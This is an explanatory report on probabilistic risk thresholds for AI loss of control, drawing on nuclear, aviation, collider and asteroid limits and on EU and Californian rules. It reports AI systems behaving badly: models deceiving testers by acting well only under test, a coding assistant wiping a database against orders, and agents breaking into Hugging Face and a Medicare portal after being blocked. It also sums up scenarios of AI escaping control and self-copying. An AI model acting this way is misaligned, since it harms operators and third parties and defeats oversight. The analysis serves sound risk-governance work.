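# Setting probabilistic risk thresholds for AI misalignment and loss of control

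## Risk thresholds and why loss of control is a hard case for them

A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on the probability of a harm of a given severity. If an aircraft maker calculates that a fatal fault is more likely than the limit allows, it must redesign the part or keep the plane on the ground. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation, shipping and rocket launches have used such limits for decades. Researchers and governments have recently asked whether companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems should work under them too. The approach transfers fairly well to some dangers, such as criminals using a model to help with cyberattacks. It transfers worst to loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Nobody knows how large that harm could be, and there is no record of past cases from which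 to estimate its probability.

Every threshold needs a severity and a probability. The probability is the threshold's tolerance, and it is meaningful only for a stated period or occasion. For instance, the United States aviation regulator wants the chance of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" to stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. The same figure per flight or per year would be a different limit.

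### Risk, capability and compute

Much of the current vocabulary comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), where "frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They distinguish risk thresholds from two other kinds of limit that AI companies and lawmakers already use.

A compute threshold is a cutoff for the amount of calculation used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations counts as posing "systemic risk", and its maker takes on extra duties. Anyone with the training records can check the figure, and a company can forecast it before training starts. But it is a poor measure of harm, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

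A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safety measures, whatever the estimated risk. For example, the threshold might be the ability to give workable instructions for obtaining a biological weapon. Testers can measure abilities far more reliably than they can estimate risks, and by mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies built on capability thresholds. But these thresholds don't account for how likely harm is. A model with a dangerous ability may do no damage if no terrorist can get access to it or if society has strengthened its defences in time.

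A risk threshold applies to the harm itself. A company might, for example, refuse to release a model that raised the chance of a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points. Risk thresholds are much closer than capability thresholds to what the public cares about, but they are much harder to check. When Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, participants generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating the risks are lacking. Because such estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions for now, mostly by helping companies choose their capability thresholds. Companies have not always used the term this way. In 2023 OpenAI used "risk thresholds" for limits that it had defined by capability.

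### How other industries draw the line

Accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill a thousand call for different limits, which regulators often show together on a frequency-fatality (F-N) diagram. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes are logarithmic. The regulator draws a limit line that slopes down to the right, and the analyst plots a plant's estimated frequencies as a curve. The plant fails if its curve rises above the line at any point.

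The slope of that line is a moral choice. With a slope of −1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch nuclear regulator is stricter about big accidents, requiring one ten times as deadly to be a hundred times as rare. It allows a yearly probability of 10^-5/N² for an accident with 10 × N deaths, which is 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths, 1 in 10 million for a hundred and 1 in a billion for a thousand.

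When nobody can supply figures, risk managers use a risk matrix. This is a grid, often five by five, with grades of likelihood along one side and grades of consequence along the other, and each cell has a priority class. The top grade of consequence has no upper limit, so an accident that kills ten thousand people and one that kills everybody can get the same consequence grade.

Many regulators set two risk thresholds and treat risks between them differently from those above or below. The British version is the best documented. After the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, the inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, asked the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace dangers, to publish the levels of risk it would tolerate. HSE's answer, in the revised edition of *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), has three bands. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000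 a year to any member of the public, from any large industrial plant, is intolerable. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable, and nobody need spend money on reducing it as long as the existing precautions stay in place. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk, which means living with it for the sake of some benefit while continuing to watch and reduce it, from accepting a risk, which means taking it more or less as it stands.

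Under the legal test of "reasonably practicable", the operator may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Neither the courts nor the regulators have a formula for "gross", but the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which licenses British reactors, takes a factor of ten as its starting point for high risks (*Risk-informed regulatory decision-making*, 2024). Suppose that a new valve would prevent 0.3 expected deaths over the life of a plant. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. The benefit is then roughly £500,000, and with a factor of ten the operator has to fit the valve unless it costs more than about £5 million.

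The two British limits protect individuals, typically the person living nearest the site. They do not cap the chance of a disaster, so regulators also consider societal risk, the risk of many deaths from one event. The difference matters little for a small works with few neighbours but a great deal for a harm that could reach everyone. An event with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing all eight billion people alive would put each of them at the British limit for the public, and its expected loss (probability multiplied by the size of the harm) would be 800,000 deaths a year.

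### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment and loss of control can each occur alone, but people often discuss them together because the scenario that worries researchers most involves both, with a capable system that has unintended aims resisting attempts to correct it.

Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other. A customer-service model that has learned to win good ratings by promising refunds the company does not give is misaligned, but it is still under control, because an engineer can withdraw it that afternoon and retrain it. Control can also be lost when every system does exactly what its operators ask. Suppose a country's banks, ports and power grid hand more and more decisions to such software, and over the years the staff who could run things by hand retire.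 When the operators want the decisions back, they cannot take them without causing blackouts and unpaid wages. A saboteur could cause the same result faster by releasing an agent that copies itself from machine to machine, if the agent does what the saboteur wanted but even the saboteur cannot recall it.

A threshold for loss of control must specify whose contribution to the risk it limits. For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting marginal risk, the increase that AI causes, rather than total risk. Attacks on power stations, for example, predate language models, so a developer is responsible only for the risk it adds. The increase should be measured in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from sharks. Loss of control over AI is their example of a new risk, with no earlier level to subtract, so it makes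 sense to limit the total. But a company may still bring in a baseline by arguing that its rivals are about to release similar systems and that its own therefore adds next to nothing. If every leading company reasons this way, each finds a negligible increase, and the rest of the world bears the whole risk.

### Three conditions that loss of control strains

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan looked for lessons in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and concluded that no other sector resembles advanced AI in all its key features. The older industries can set probabilities mainly because they have an upper limit on credible harm, past cases to count, and repeated, similar trials.

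A limit for a chemical works can be based on how many people live within reach of the gas cloud. HSE's withdrawn guidance had operators estimate the greatest number of people an accident could kill. For reactors, HSE chose a reference accident with 100 to 1,000 deaths, immediate or eventual, and made allowance for larger and rarer ones. Loss of control has no natural reference accident, because its outcomes range from costly disruption to human extinction. Extending the older lines does not help much. The Dutch line, which has a slope of −2, allows an annual probability of 1 in 100,000 at ten deaths. Extended to eight billion deaths, it allows about 1.6 in 10^23 a year, a figure that no test or argument could support. A line of slope −1 through the same starting point allows about 1 in 80 trillion. The two lines differ by a factor of 100 at a thousand deaths, which is within the range regulators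 know, and by a factor of 800 million at extinction. The world's population could serve as the largest credible harm if only the deaths of living people count, but it is so far beyond the accidents for which regulators drew their lines that the limit would depend almost entirely on the choice of slope, which is a matter of judgement even at a thousand deaths.

HSE could estimate from past cases that chemical accidents killing 100 people or more happened about once in four years worldwide. Severe reactor accidents were too rare for that, so nuclear engineers use probabilistic safety analysis. They split an accident into steps, look up the recorded failure rates of similar equipment and of people doing similar tasks, and combine them into a figure for the whole plant. In 1988 HSE's calculations put the chance of an uncontrolled release from a modern reactor at about 1 in a million a year, but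 it widened the estimate to between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 to allow for what it could not quantify, especially human error. For loss of control, both kinds of evidence are weak. There is no lasting case to count, and the steps that might lead to one have no settled failure rates. Koessler and colleagues add that researchers understand poorly how AI systems work and why they fail, and that companies have the knowledge of the models while governments have the intelligence on who might misuse them. They propose collecting data on near misses and small-scale harms. This would help, but estimating the probability of catastrophe from small incidents also requires knowing how often they lead to one.

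The aviation figure also depends on repetition. A billion flight-hours is about 114,000 years in the air, so no single aircraft could demonstrate that it meets the limit. The figure is meaningful because a large fleet of similar aircraft makes similar journeys, and each hour is another trial. HSE, with about 35 British reactors in operation, declined to name the largest tolerable number of future ones, partly because it did not know what risks the new designs would bring. AI developers are in that position with each new model. It is also unsettled whether limits should apply per model or per year. A limit of 1% per model would still allow an 18% chance that at least one of twenty independent releases in a year goes wrong. A yearly limit avoids this but, as Koessler and colleagues note, may miss harms that take longer than a year to develop.

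Perhaps the deepest difficulty with trials is that a misaligned system could tell a test from real use and behave well only in the test. ONR does not use its numerical framework for security because an "intelligent adversary" plans its actions and so does not lend itself to numerical estimates. ONR had saboteurs in mind, but a system that deceived its testers would make the test statistics unreliable for the same reason. Behrens and Özcan already count deception under testing among the things advanced models can do. Testers can run the same model thousands of times at little cost, which engineers cannot do with a reactor, but the value of those runs depends on whether the model behaves in use as it did in the test.

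### From academic question to legal duty

Risk thresholds for AI were mostly a specialist topic until the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies committed to set out thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Governments declared a similar intention. The companies could define their thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or where the model is used. A month later, Koessler and colleagues saw capability thresholds spreading but no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm.

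Rules that mention loss of control followed in 2025. Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess a short list of risks, which comprises loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and must write down their criteria for judging each risk acceptable. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user and contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The California law therefore sets a threshold for severity, but neither it nor the European code sets one for probability, so companies must decide for themselves what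 probability is too high.

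## Defining the outcome that the threshold limits

A company has to define an event before it can decide what probability of that event is too high. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would be very strict if the event were an AI agent making a purchase its user had not approved, and very lax if the event were human extinction. People have used "loss of control" for both. The definition also determines what evidence is relevant to the limit, since assessors can count unapproved purchases but have no past cases of human extinction.

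### Three degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, have tried to sort these uses into three degrees. A deviation does some harm, but people can contain it easily. In one of their examples, a coding assistant wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. In one of their scenarios, security software locks administrators out of the systems that run hospitals and ports, and resists removal while people slowly take it offline. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, and extinction is the main example. They count only the bounded and strict degrees as loss of control.

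Two criteria, severity and persistence, separate the degrees. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting whatever it has already started. For example, if an AI system designed a virus that was then released, engineers might shut the system down on the first day, but the epidemic would still spread.

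To see how researchers use the term "loss of control", Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for passages that explained step by step how an outcome came about and fitted at least one of four published definitions. They found 40 scenarios, but only 12 were specific enough for them to estimate the cost. They used economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, reasoning that worse disasters and longer disasters both cost more. Some of the figures are very rough. For the scenario involving hospitals and ports, they scaled up the damage from Hurricanes Sandy and Maria to the whole United States and got a range of $1.3 trillion to $25 trillion.

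| Scenario | Estimated cost | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals money and bribes people to approve its work | $3 billion | Bounded |
| Email assistants make American adults more anxious | $6.3 billion a year | Bounded |
| AI systems that run power grids impose blackouts | $2.3 trillion | Bounded |
| AI-directed forces escalate a clash between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | Bounded |
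| Security software paralyses hospitals and ports | $13.3 trillion | Bounded |
| Terrorists release biological weapons that an AI system helped them make | $14.4 trillion | Bounded |
| People shut down a runaway network of automated companies, at the price of decades of hardship | $16.7 trillion | Bounded |
| An AI system releases a virus that kills about 30% of people | $120 trillion | Bounded |
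| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | Strict |

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion. In 2011 the US government treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and they adjusted that figure for inflation. They draw the upper line at existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but they found no published figure for it and chose it for illustration.

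None of the 12 scenarios qualified as a deviation, and Stix and colleagues infer that the term does not cover the kind of AI failure that already happens. That is a fair description of how people use the term, but people who write scenarios about future AI tend to pick disasters, so it is weak evidence about whether a regulator should ignore smaller events. A guess can also decide which side of the lower line a scenario falls on. The email scenario costs $6.3 billion because of an assumption that anxiety disorders rise by one percentage point among American adults. With a rise of 0.2 points, the cost would be about $1.3 billion and the scenario would be a deviation.

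A larger problem is that each scenario has a single dollar figure for both severity and persistence, so persistence had no separate effect on where the scenario was placed. Stix and colleagues regard the two as nearly equivalent for these 12 cases and invite others to find better measures. But suppose an agent copied itself onto thousands of machines, did no damage, and proved impossible to delete. It would count as a deviation by cost, even though its persistence would put it near the top. There is good reason for a loss of control threshold to cover that event, because nobody could correct anything the agent did afterwards. Persistence could be measured separately, for example by how long operators need to stop the system and whatever it has started.

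### How the wording of a law changes what counts

The safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition is broad because losing any one of the three abilities is enough, and it sets no minimum harm. The International AI Safety Report, a survey by an international panel of researchers, has a narrower definition that requires there to be "no clear path to regaining control".

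California's SB 53 does not define loss of control, but the idea appears at two levels in the statute's text (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The higher level is "catastrophic risk", which has a minimum of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The lower level is a "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. Developers must report such an incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

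Whether the deleted database counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. The European definition, read literally, includes it because the user could not reliably direct the assistant. Stix and colleagues think this reading is wrong. The code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. One company's lost data does not have that impact. The incident also falls outside the International AI Safety Report's definition, because the user regained control easily, and outside the Californian one, because nobody was hurt. If the assistant had behaved the same way but the database had held a hospital's prescriptions, and one patient had received the wrong dose as a result, the event could be a critical safety incident in California.

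*The Missing Boundary* (2026), a study of autonomous agents, uses a much wider definition. Under it, loss of control occurs when an agent takes an action its operator has not authorised, the action changes something in the outside world, and no safeguard prevents the change. Blocked attempts and stated intentions do not count, but the deleted database does. An auditor can apply this test from records of what changed, without working out what the model was trying to do.

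With that definition, a threshold would be easy to check, but it would mostly limit minor events, and the yearly probability of at least one somewhere in the world would already be close to 1. With the International AI Safety Report's definition, the threshold would limit the events people fear, but there would be no cases from which to calculate a rate. A regulator could set a limit for each kind of event, as long as it did not treat compliance with the first limit as evidence of compliance with the second.

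### What "unbounded" harm can mean

Killing everyone now alive would be a bounded harm of about eight billion deaths, so a severity scale can include it, though this may be what people mean when they call the harm from loss of control unbounded. Apollo's scale measures it in dollars. Stix and colleagues valued extinction at about $550 trillion by averaging the total wealth of the world, about $487 trillion, and an older estimate of $600 trillion that values a life at $50,000. At HSE's figure of about £1.65 million per prevented death, eight billion deaths would come to roughly £13 quadrillion, more than twenty times as much. The scale is also logarithmic, running from 0 at $1 to 100 at about $550 trillion, so a virus that kills 30% of people scores about 96 and extinction scores 100. A reader of the chart could easily think these outcomes are about equally bad.

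The harm may instead include everyone who would have lived later. At roughly the present rate of 130 million births a year, 130 billion people would be born in the next thousand years, 16 times as many as are alive now, and 130 trillion in the next million. A severity scale can hold either figure, but the assessor's guess about how long humanity would otherwise last then determines the severity. If humanity would otherwise last forever, the expected loss is infinite at any probability above zero.

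Some of the worst outcomes could involve no deaths. The philosopher Leonard Dung, whose scenario is one of Apollo's 12, describes permanent disempowerment as humanity never again being able to determine its own future, and compares it with what humans have done to chimpanzees. People might still live long and comfortable lives. Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment, so Stix and colleagues treated his scenario as extinction when they estimated its harm. They left disempowerment itself out of their study because its nature is so uncertain. A frequency-fatality diagram cannot show an outcome without deaths, since a logarithmic axis has no zero. Under the Californian definition, disempowerment would count as a catastrophe only if people were hurt or property was damaged.

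The European wording handles this case better because it sets no minimum level of harm and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists permanent irreversibility among the features that can contribute to a systemic risk. A scale can include a permanent loss of this kind only as a category described in words. A regulator that wants to limit it has to define the condition, for instance that no person or institution can still shut the systems down, and set a maximum probability for it.

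### Two incidents from 2026 as precursor events

Irreversible loss of control has not happened, but smaller incidents that could be steps toward it have. This report uses the term "precursor events" for them. The European code has a similar concept, the "near miss", which is a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not.

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills, with reduced safeguards, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), OpenAI reported that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the production units that process datasets, gained full administrative access to at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity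 on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI said the breach had not affected its own customers' data.

In an earlier incident that came to light later, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine entered parts of an Australian government website, the Medicare statistics portal, on 18 June after the site had blocked access to some of the information it was looking for. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was slightly more guarded in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), qualifying his assurance about personal information with "at this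 stage".

On Apollo's scale, both incidents are deviations. The accounts give no sign of damage near $1.4 billion, and people regained control of the systems in both cases. The Hugging Face breach is more serious because several agents acted together and reached a company's working systems. It also partly resembles the $3 billion scenario in Apollo's table, in which an AI system breaks into other computers to run copies of itself and steal money. The degree measures how much harm an event did but not how far it went along a dangerous path, so a register of precursor events needs to record both.

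Assessors can measure many features of such incidents, including how many machines and files the agents reached and how long people took to notice. But to count incidents, they have to decide what one event is. The Hugging Face breach could be one incident, or 41 if each affected unit is counted separately. The total also depends on who is counting and when. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing misaligned behaviour by its models. Anyone counting incidents at the end of July would have missed it. OpenAI told the Australian agency that runs the portal on 10 September, 30 days after discovering the breach.

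Reporting rules also affect the count. From January 2027, a California state office will publish yearly aggregate information on critical safety incidents. Neither the Hugging Face nor the Medicare breach would qualify as a loss of control under California's rules, because nobody was hurt. A regulator could include them only under another category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The European threshold is lower in this respect. According to the law firm BCLP, companies that sign the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two.

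Even a complete count of incidents would not give the rate of irreversible events. Suppose developers recorded 200 break-ins by AI agents in a year and contained them all. The yearly rate of irreversible events that begin this way is the number of break-ins per year multiplied by the probability that a break-in becomes impossible to contain. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, we should expect an average of one irreversible event every five years. If it is 1 in 10 million, we should expect one every 50,000 years. The chance of containing all 200 break-ins is 82% in the first case and almost 100% in the second, so the record is only weak evidence about which probability is correct.

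More years of data would help only if the later incidents happened in similar conditions. *The Missing Boundary* reports an experiment with 1,800 agent runs that varied the pressure to reach a goal, the strength of the limits on the agent, and whether a harmful action was available. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), harmful effects appeared only when the limits were weakened and a harmful action was available, and they disappeared when the researchers restored the limits. An incident rate therefore applies only to particular agents in a particular environment. OpenAI's agents had reduced safeguards in July, and the company has since promised tighter network restrictions and more isolated tests, so July's rate does not apply to ordinary use or to the next round of testing.

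Small incidents can still provide figures for single steps, such as how often agents get out of a test environment or how long people take to notice, and analysts can use these in a model of the whole path. But registers include only the incidents that somebody detected. A system able to escape for good would probably also be better at hiding, so its early steps are the most likely to be missing. Some paths may have no incidents at all. Stix and colleagues point out that people can lose control gradually, with no clear moment when it happens. In the earlier example of the banks, ports and power grid, the operators hand over each decision willingly, so there is no unauthorised action to report.

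## Taking a tolerance from other hazardous activities

A regulator that has defined loss of control still has to decide what probability of it to tolerate. One common approach is to start from a probability that people already live with, such as the chance of a reactor meltdown, and lower it to allow for the greater harm. The starting figure has some authority because regulators have used it and the public has put up with it. The adjustment has much less authority, yet for extinction it largely determines the final figure.

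### Compton's limit for the first atomic test

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American bomb project, later discussed this in an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2000) gives Compton's limit as three in a million. In that account, he would not have gone ahead if the chance of global catastrophe had proved greater, but calculations had put it at "slightly less". Other accounts give the limit as one in three million or 3 in 100,000, so the highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 90.

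About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Compton was apparently willing to accept that to build the bomb in wartime. Kent notes that readers in 1959 do not seem to have been troubled by it.

Kent doubts that any calculation lay behind the number. In their Los Alamos analysis, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave strong physical arguments against a runaway reaction, but no probability and no basis for calculating one. They acknowledged a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the original research, about the number. Bethe replied through a colleague that the analysis was definitive and did not allow any meaningful statement about probabilities. He suggested that Compton had made the figure up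 "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large.

Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since Compton never corrected Buck's account. The figure is therefore decent evidence of what one senior scientist would tolerate, but no evidence of what the risk was. The estimate also fell suspiciously close to the limit, just under it, and because both numbers came from the same person years later, nobody can tell whether the limit came first. The "Compton constant", a proposed figure for the probability that people lose control of advanced AI, is named after Compton.

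### Why the collider bounds were not reassuring

Kent wrote mainly about a newer worry. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to collide gold nuclei in a machine called RHIC. Some people feared that the collisions might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would fuse with ordinary matter in a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. Most physicists found the theoretical arguments against this convincing. Two groups also looked for evidence from cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in nature. If such collisions made killer strangelets, the Moon would probably not have lasted 4.5 billion years, and stars would be turning into strange matter at a rate astronomers could see.

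Dar and colleagues concluded from the rate of exploding stars that the chance of RHIC quickly destroying the Earth during its ten-year run was below 2 in 100 million, a bound they called "safe and stringent". Busza and colleagues used the Moon's survival and got bounds between 2 in 100 billion and 1 in 100,000, depending on how cautious their assumptions were.

Kent multiplied a probability of 1 in 50 million by the world population of six billion and got 120 expected deaths. The most cautious bound from the Moon allowed 60,000 expected deaths. Keeping expected deaths below one requires a probability of less than about 1 in 6 billion, and only the least cautious of the Moon figures was that low.

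Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on the question at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd". Kent defends it with two assumptions. The first is that society should be averse to risk, as people are when they buy insurance that costs more than their average loss, so a gamble with lives is at least as bad as the certain loss of the average number. The second is that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing six billion people is then at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Kent thinks it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and he guesses that most people would have put the limit at ten or fewer.

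That last judgement already reflects RHIC's purpose. Governments approve motorways on which they expect people to die, so a project with larger benefits might get a higher limit. This is an objection to setting the limit at ten, not to the multiplication.

De Rujula would be right to object to anyone who read the 120 as a forecast. The collider figures were upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. The physicists argued that if the risk were above a certain value, they should have seen something that they had not seen. This doesn't show how far below that value the risk lies, and if current theory is right, the risk is exactly zero. Kent advises treating a bound as though it were the true risk when deciding whether the bound alone is good enough. If we would refuse to go ahead knowing that the risk was 2 in 100 million, then a bound of that size is not sufficient, and the rest of the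 case has to come from other arguments. AI developers face the same problem if they can show only that the yearly risk of losing control is below 1 in 1,000, even if they believe it is far lower.

Some of the physicists misread their own bounds. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and if each carried a risk of 2 in 100 million, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63%. In the first version of their paper, Busza and colleagues described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving a "comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed such remarks and declined to say what risk was acceptable. But Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the strength of the first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it.

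In a note added in 2015, Kent pointed out that even the bounds based on the Moon's survival were weaker than they looked. Each was set at the level of risk at which cosmic rays would have made one dangerous strangelet, on average, in the Moon's lifetime. At that level the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is poor evidence that the risk is lower. Bounds that hold with 95% confidence would be about three times weaker.

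### Kent's limit from radiation policy

Kent compared the physicists' bounds with the limits that apply to other hazards, which none of them had done. He started with the rules of the UK's National Radiological Protection Board for sites that store solid nuclear waste. An operator had to keep the yearly risk of serious harm to health below 1 in 100,000, and to keep reducing it until it was below 1 in a million. Rare natural events that might cause a serious release had a separate limit of 1 in a million a year. These figures applied to the "critical group", the people whose homes or habits exposed them most, usually between a few and a few hundred.

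Kent took the policy to mean that a yearly risk above 10^-6 of killing about five people is unacceptable. Six billion is 1.2 billion times five. If N deaths are at least N times as bad as one, the limit has to fall by at least the same factor:

10^-6 ÷ 1.2 billion ≈ 8 × 10^-16, or about 10^-15 a year.

Kent regards a risk of one in a quadrillion (10^-15) as the most that a consistent policy could allow, because the figure includes no extra aversion to huge disasters and counts only people alive now. He gets 10^-22 by also counting everyone who might be born over the next billion years, but that figure depends on how much weight future lives deserve.

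Choices that seem minor can change the result substantially. If the event killed a critical group of 300, the same division would give 5 × 10^-14. If the calculation also started from the Board's upper limit of 1 in 100,000, it would give 5 × 10^-13, about 500 times Kent's figure.

The first step has a larger problem. If the Board's figures limit the risk to each person in the group, as the British individual limits do, then the size of the group does not matter, and an extinction risk of 1 in a million a year would comply. Kent's derivation treats the rule as a limit on societal risk, which is reasonable, since nearly everyone would think that killing everyone is worse than killing five. But the Board's policy gave no rate at which the limit should fall as the number of deaths rises, so Kent chose one himself.

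He also answered the objection that such strict limits would stop much human activity. He argued that limits of 10^-6 are already common, and that further theoretical work and cautious early experiments could almost certainly have lowered the RHIC bounds considerably. He would reconsider a strict policy if it turned out that nobody could apply it consistently, but he wanted to see specific examples first.

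### Comparing AI with asteroids and meltdowns

Some people involved in collider policy preferred to compare the risk with natural dangers. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and it might kill everyone. Allowing for the chance that some people survive, the yearly risk of extinction from asteroids is between 10^-8 and 10^-9. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk is acceptable if it is below about 10^-9 a year or, in a stricter version, far below that.

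Kent was unconvinced, though he accepted that many thoughtful people found the test reasonable. He pointed out that almost everyone now alive will die of natural causes within 120 years, yet nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year because so many die anyway. We may also be able to deflect asteroids, in which case we don't have to accept their risk.

The best-known comparison between AI and other hazardous activities comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. He told a US Senate forum in 2023 that developers should have to prove their systems safe before release, as in nuclear power, aviation and medicine. His testimony, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), gave no numerical tolerance. He gave one in a late 2025 interview with the journalist Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent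 AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, which circulates as a blog repost that does not name the original newspaper. Russell said that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, then an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion.

Russell has used other figures elsewhere. At a conference in Munich in January 2026, according to Koch in *Germansplaining*, he took the accepted risk of a meltdown to be 1 in a million a year and put the limit for extinction at 1 in 100 million, "like an asteroid". Summify's automatic summary of a 2025 podcast episode, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, gives the same two numbers and puts the natural background risk of extinction at 1 in 500 million to 1 in a billion a year. On those figures, Russell's limit for AI is five to ten times higher than the natural risk, so it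 is looser than his comparison with an asteroid implies.

When Russell raised the meltdown figure tenfold, his upper limit for extinction stayed at 1 in 100 million. He seems to have chosen a very small number for extinction and used the meltdown figure to show that it was reasonable, without a fixed rule linking the two. His argument implies that anyone who accepts a strict limit for meltdowns should accept a stricter one for extinction, but it does not settle how much stricter. Among eight billion people, an annual extinction risk of 1 in 100 million still means 80 expected deaths a year, while a meltdown that killed 1,000 people and had an annual probability of 1 in 10 million would mean 0.0001 expected deaths a year.

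Comparing current AI with these yearly limits also requires care, because some risk estimates are not yearly. Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which fits his limits if the risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000 a year. But the estimates Whitworth quotes from company heads are 10% to 25% for catastrophe at some point. In Munich, Russell compared an estimate of 1 in 10 with his yearly limit and got a factor of 10 million. If that 10% were spread over ten years, the yearly risk would be about 1%, still about a million times his limit.

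Russell also told Handelsblatt (2026) that rules are effective only if following them forces the risk down to an acceptable level, and that for extinction this level would probably be zero. That is hard to reconcile with his other figures, and it raises the separate question of whether any tolerance above zero makes sense. At the 2026 AI summit in India, he asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, as NDTV reported.

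### Limits in force elsewhere

Russell's meltdown figures are stricter than most reactor rules. The forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* collects limits from many industries, and the table shows some of them, rounded.

| Activity | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States and Japan | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Nuclear power, France, Russia, Finland and Canada | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 100,000 a year |
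| Nuclear power, France and Russia | Large release of radiation | 1 in 10 million a year |
| Homes and offices, Europe | Structural failure | 1 in 800,000 a year |
| Grandstands and concert halls, Europe | Structural failure | 1 in 10 million a year |
| Rocket launches, United States | Harm to the public | 1 in 10,000 per launch |
| Cars, international standard | Hardware fault that disables all the wheel brakes | 1 in 100 million per hour |

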